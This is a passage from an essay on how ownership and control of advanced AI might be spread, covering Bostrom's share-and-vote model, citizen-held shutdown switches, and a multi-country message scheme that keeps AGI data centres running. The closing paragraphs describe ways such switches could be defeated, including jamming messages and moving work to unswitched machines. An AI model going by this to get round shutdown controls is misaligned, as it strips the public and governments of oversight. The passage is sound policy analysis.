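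Bostrom says that his vote numbers are only illustrative and that ideally both votes and profits would be widely spread. He also doubts that Americans would really have an equal say in a national project. During the Second World War, only a few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Vice President Harry Truman didn't learn about it until Roosevelt died. So the Gini coefficient for control could be close to 1 under either plan.

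Investors don't seem to insist on votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that alongside Anthropic's public offering, seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of its stock, all of it without general voting rights. A worldwide share sale could therefore raise money and spread profits while leaving control with the founders.

Bostrom offers the model as a temporary system for the period before superintelligence arrives, and it would be easier to set up in time than a new world institution. But it spreads ownership mostly among people who already have money, and it would not spread control very far unless a law limited the special share classes.

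### Machines that citizens can switch off

A right to a vote or a dividend is worth something only while somebody enforces it. Trammell and Ho therefore consider giving each citizen some valuable equipment, fitted with a device that lets the citizen direct the equipment, shut it down or even destroy it. Citizens without jobs could then stop production, as workers do when they strike. Trammell and Ho offer this as an extreme example and acknowledge that building ways to destroy important infrastructure would be immensely dangerous.

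Bostrom has a milder version for countries that invest in AGI Corp. Suppose nine countries each use a secret key to send regular messages to the company's data centres, which keep running as long as they receive messages from at least four countries. No country could stop the data centres alone, but any six could by withholding their messages, for example if the US tried to seize foreign shareholders' property. A similar system for citizens might require messages from a minimum number of people, so that one angry person couldn't cut off a hospital's computers.

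The switches would have to work against the people with the strongest reasons to disable them. A government could jam the messages, and a company could move its most important work to machines without switches. New machines would matter most, because in an economy that grows by 10% a year, today's machines would make up at most 15% of the total after 20 years. Most of the economy would soon be beyond citizens' control unless the law required switches on every new machine too and citizens could check that they worked.
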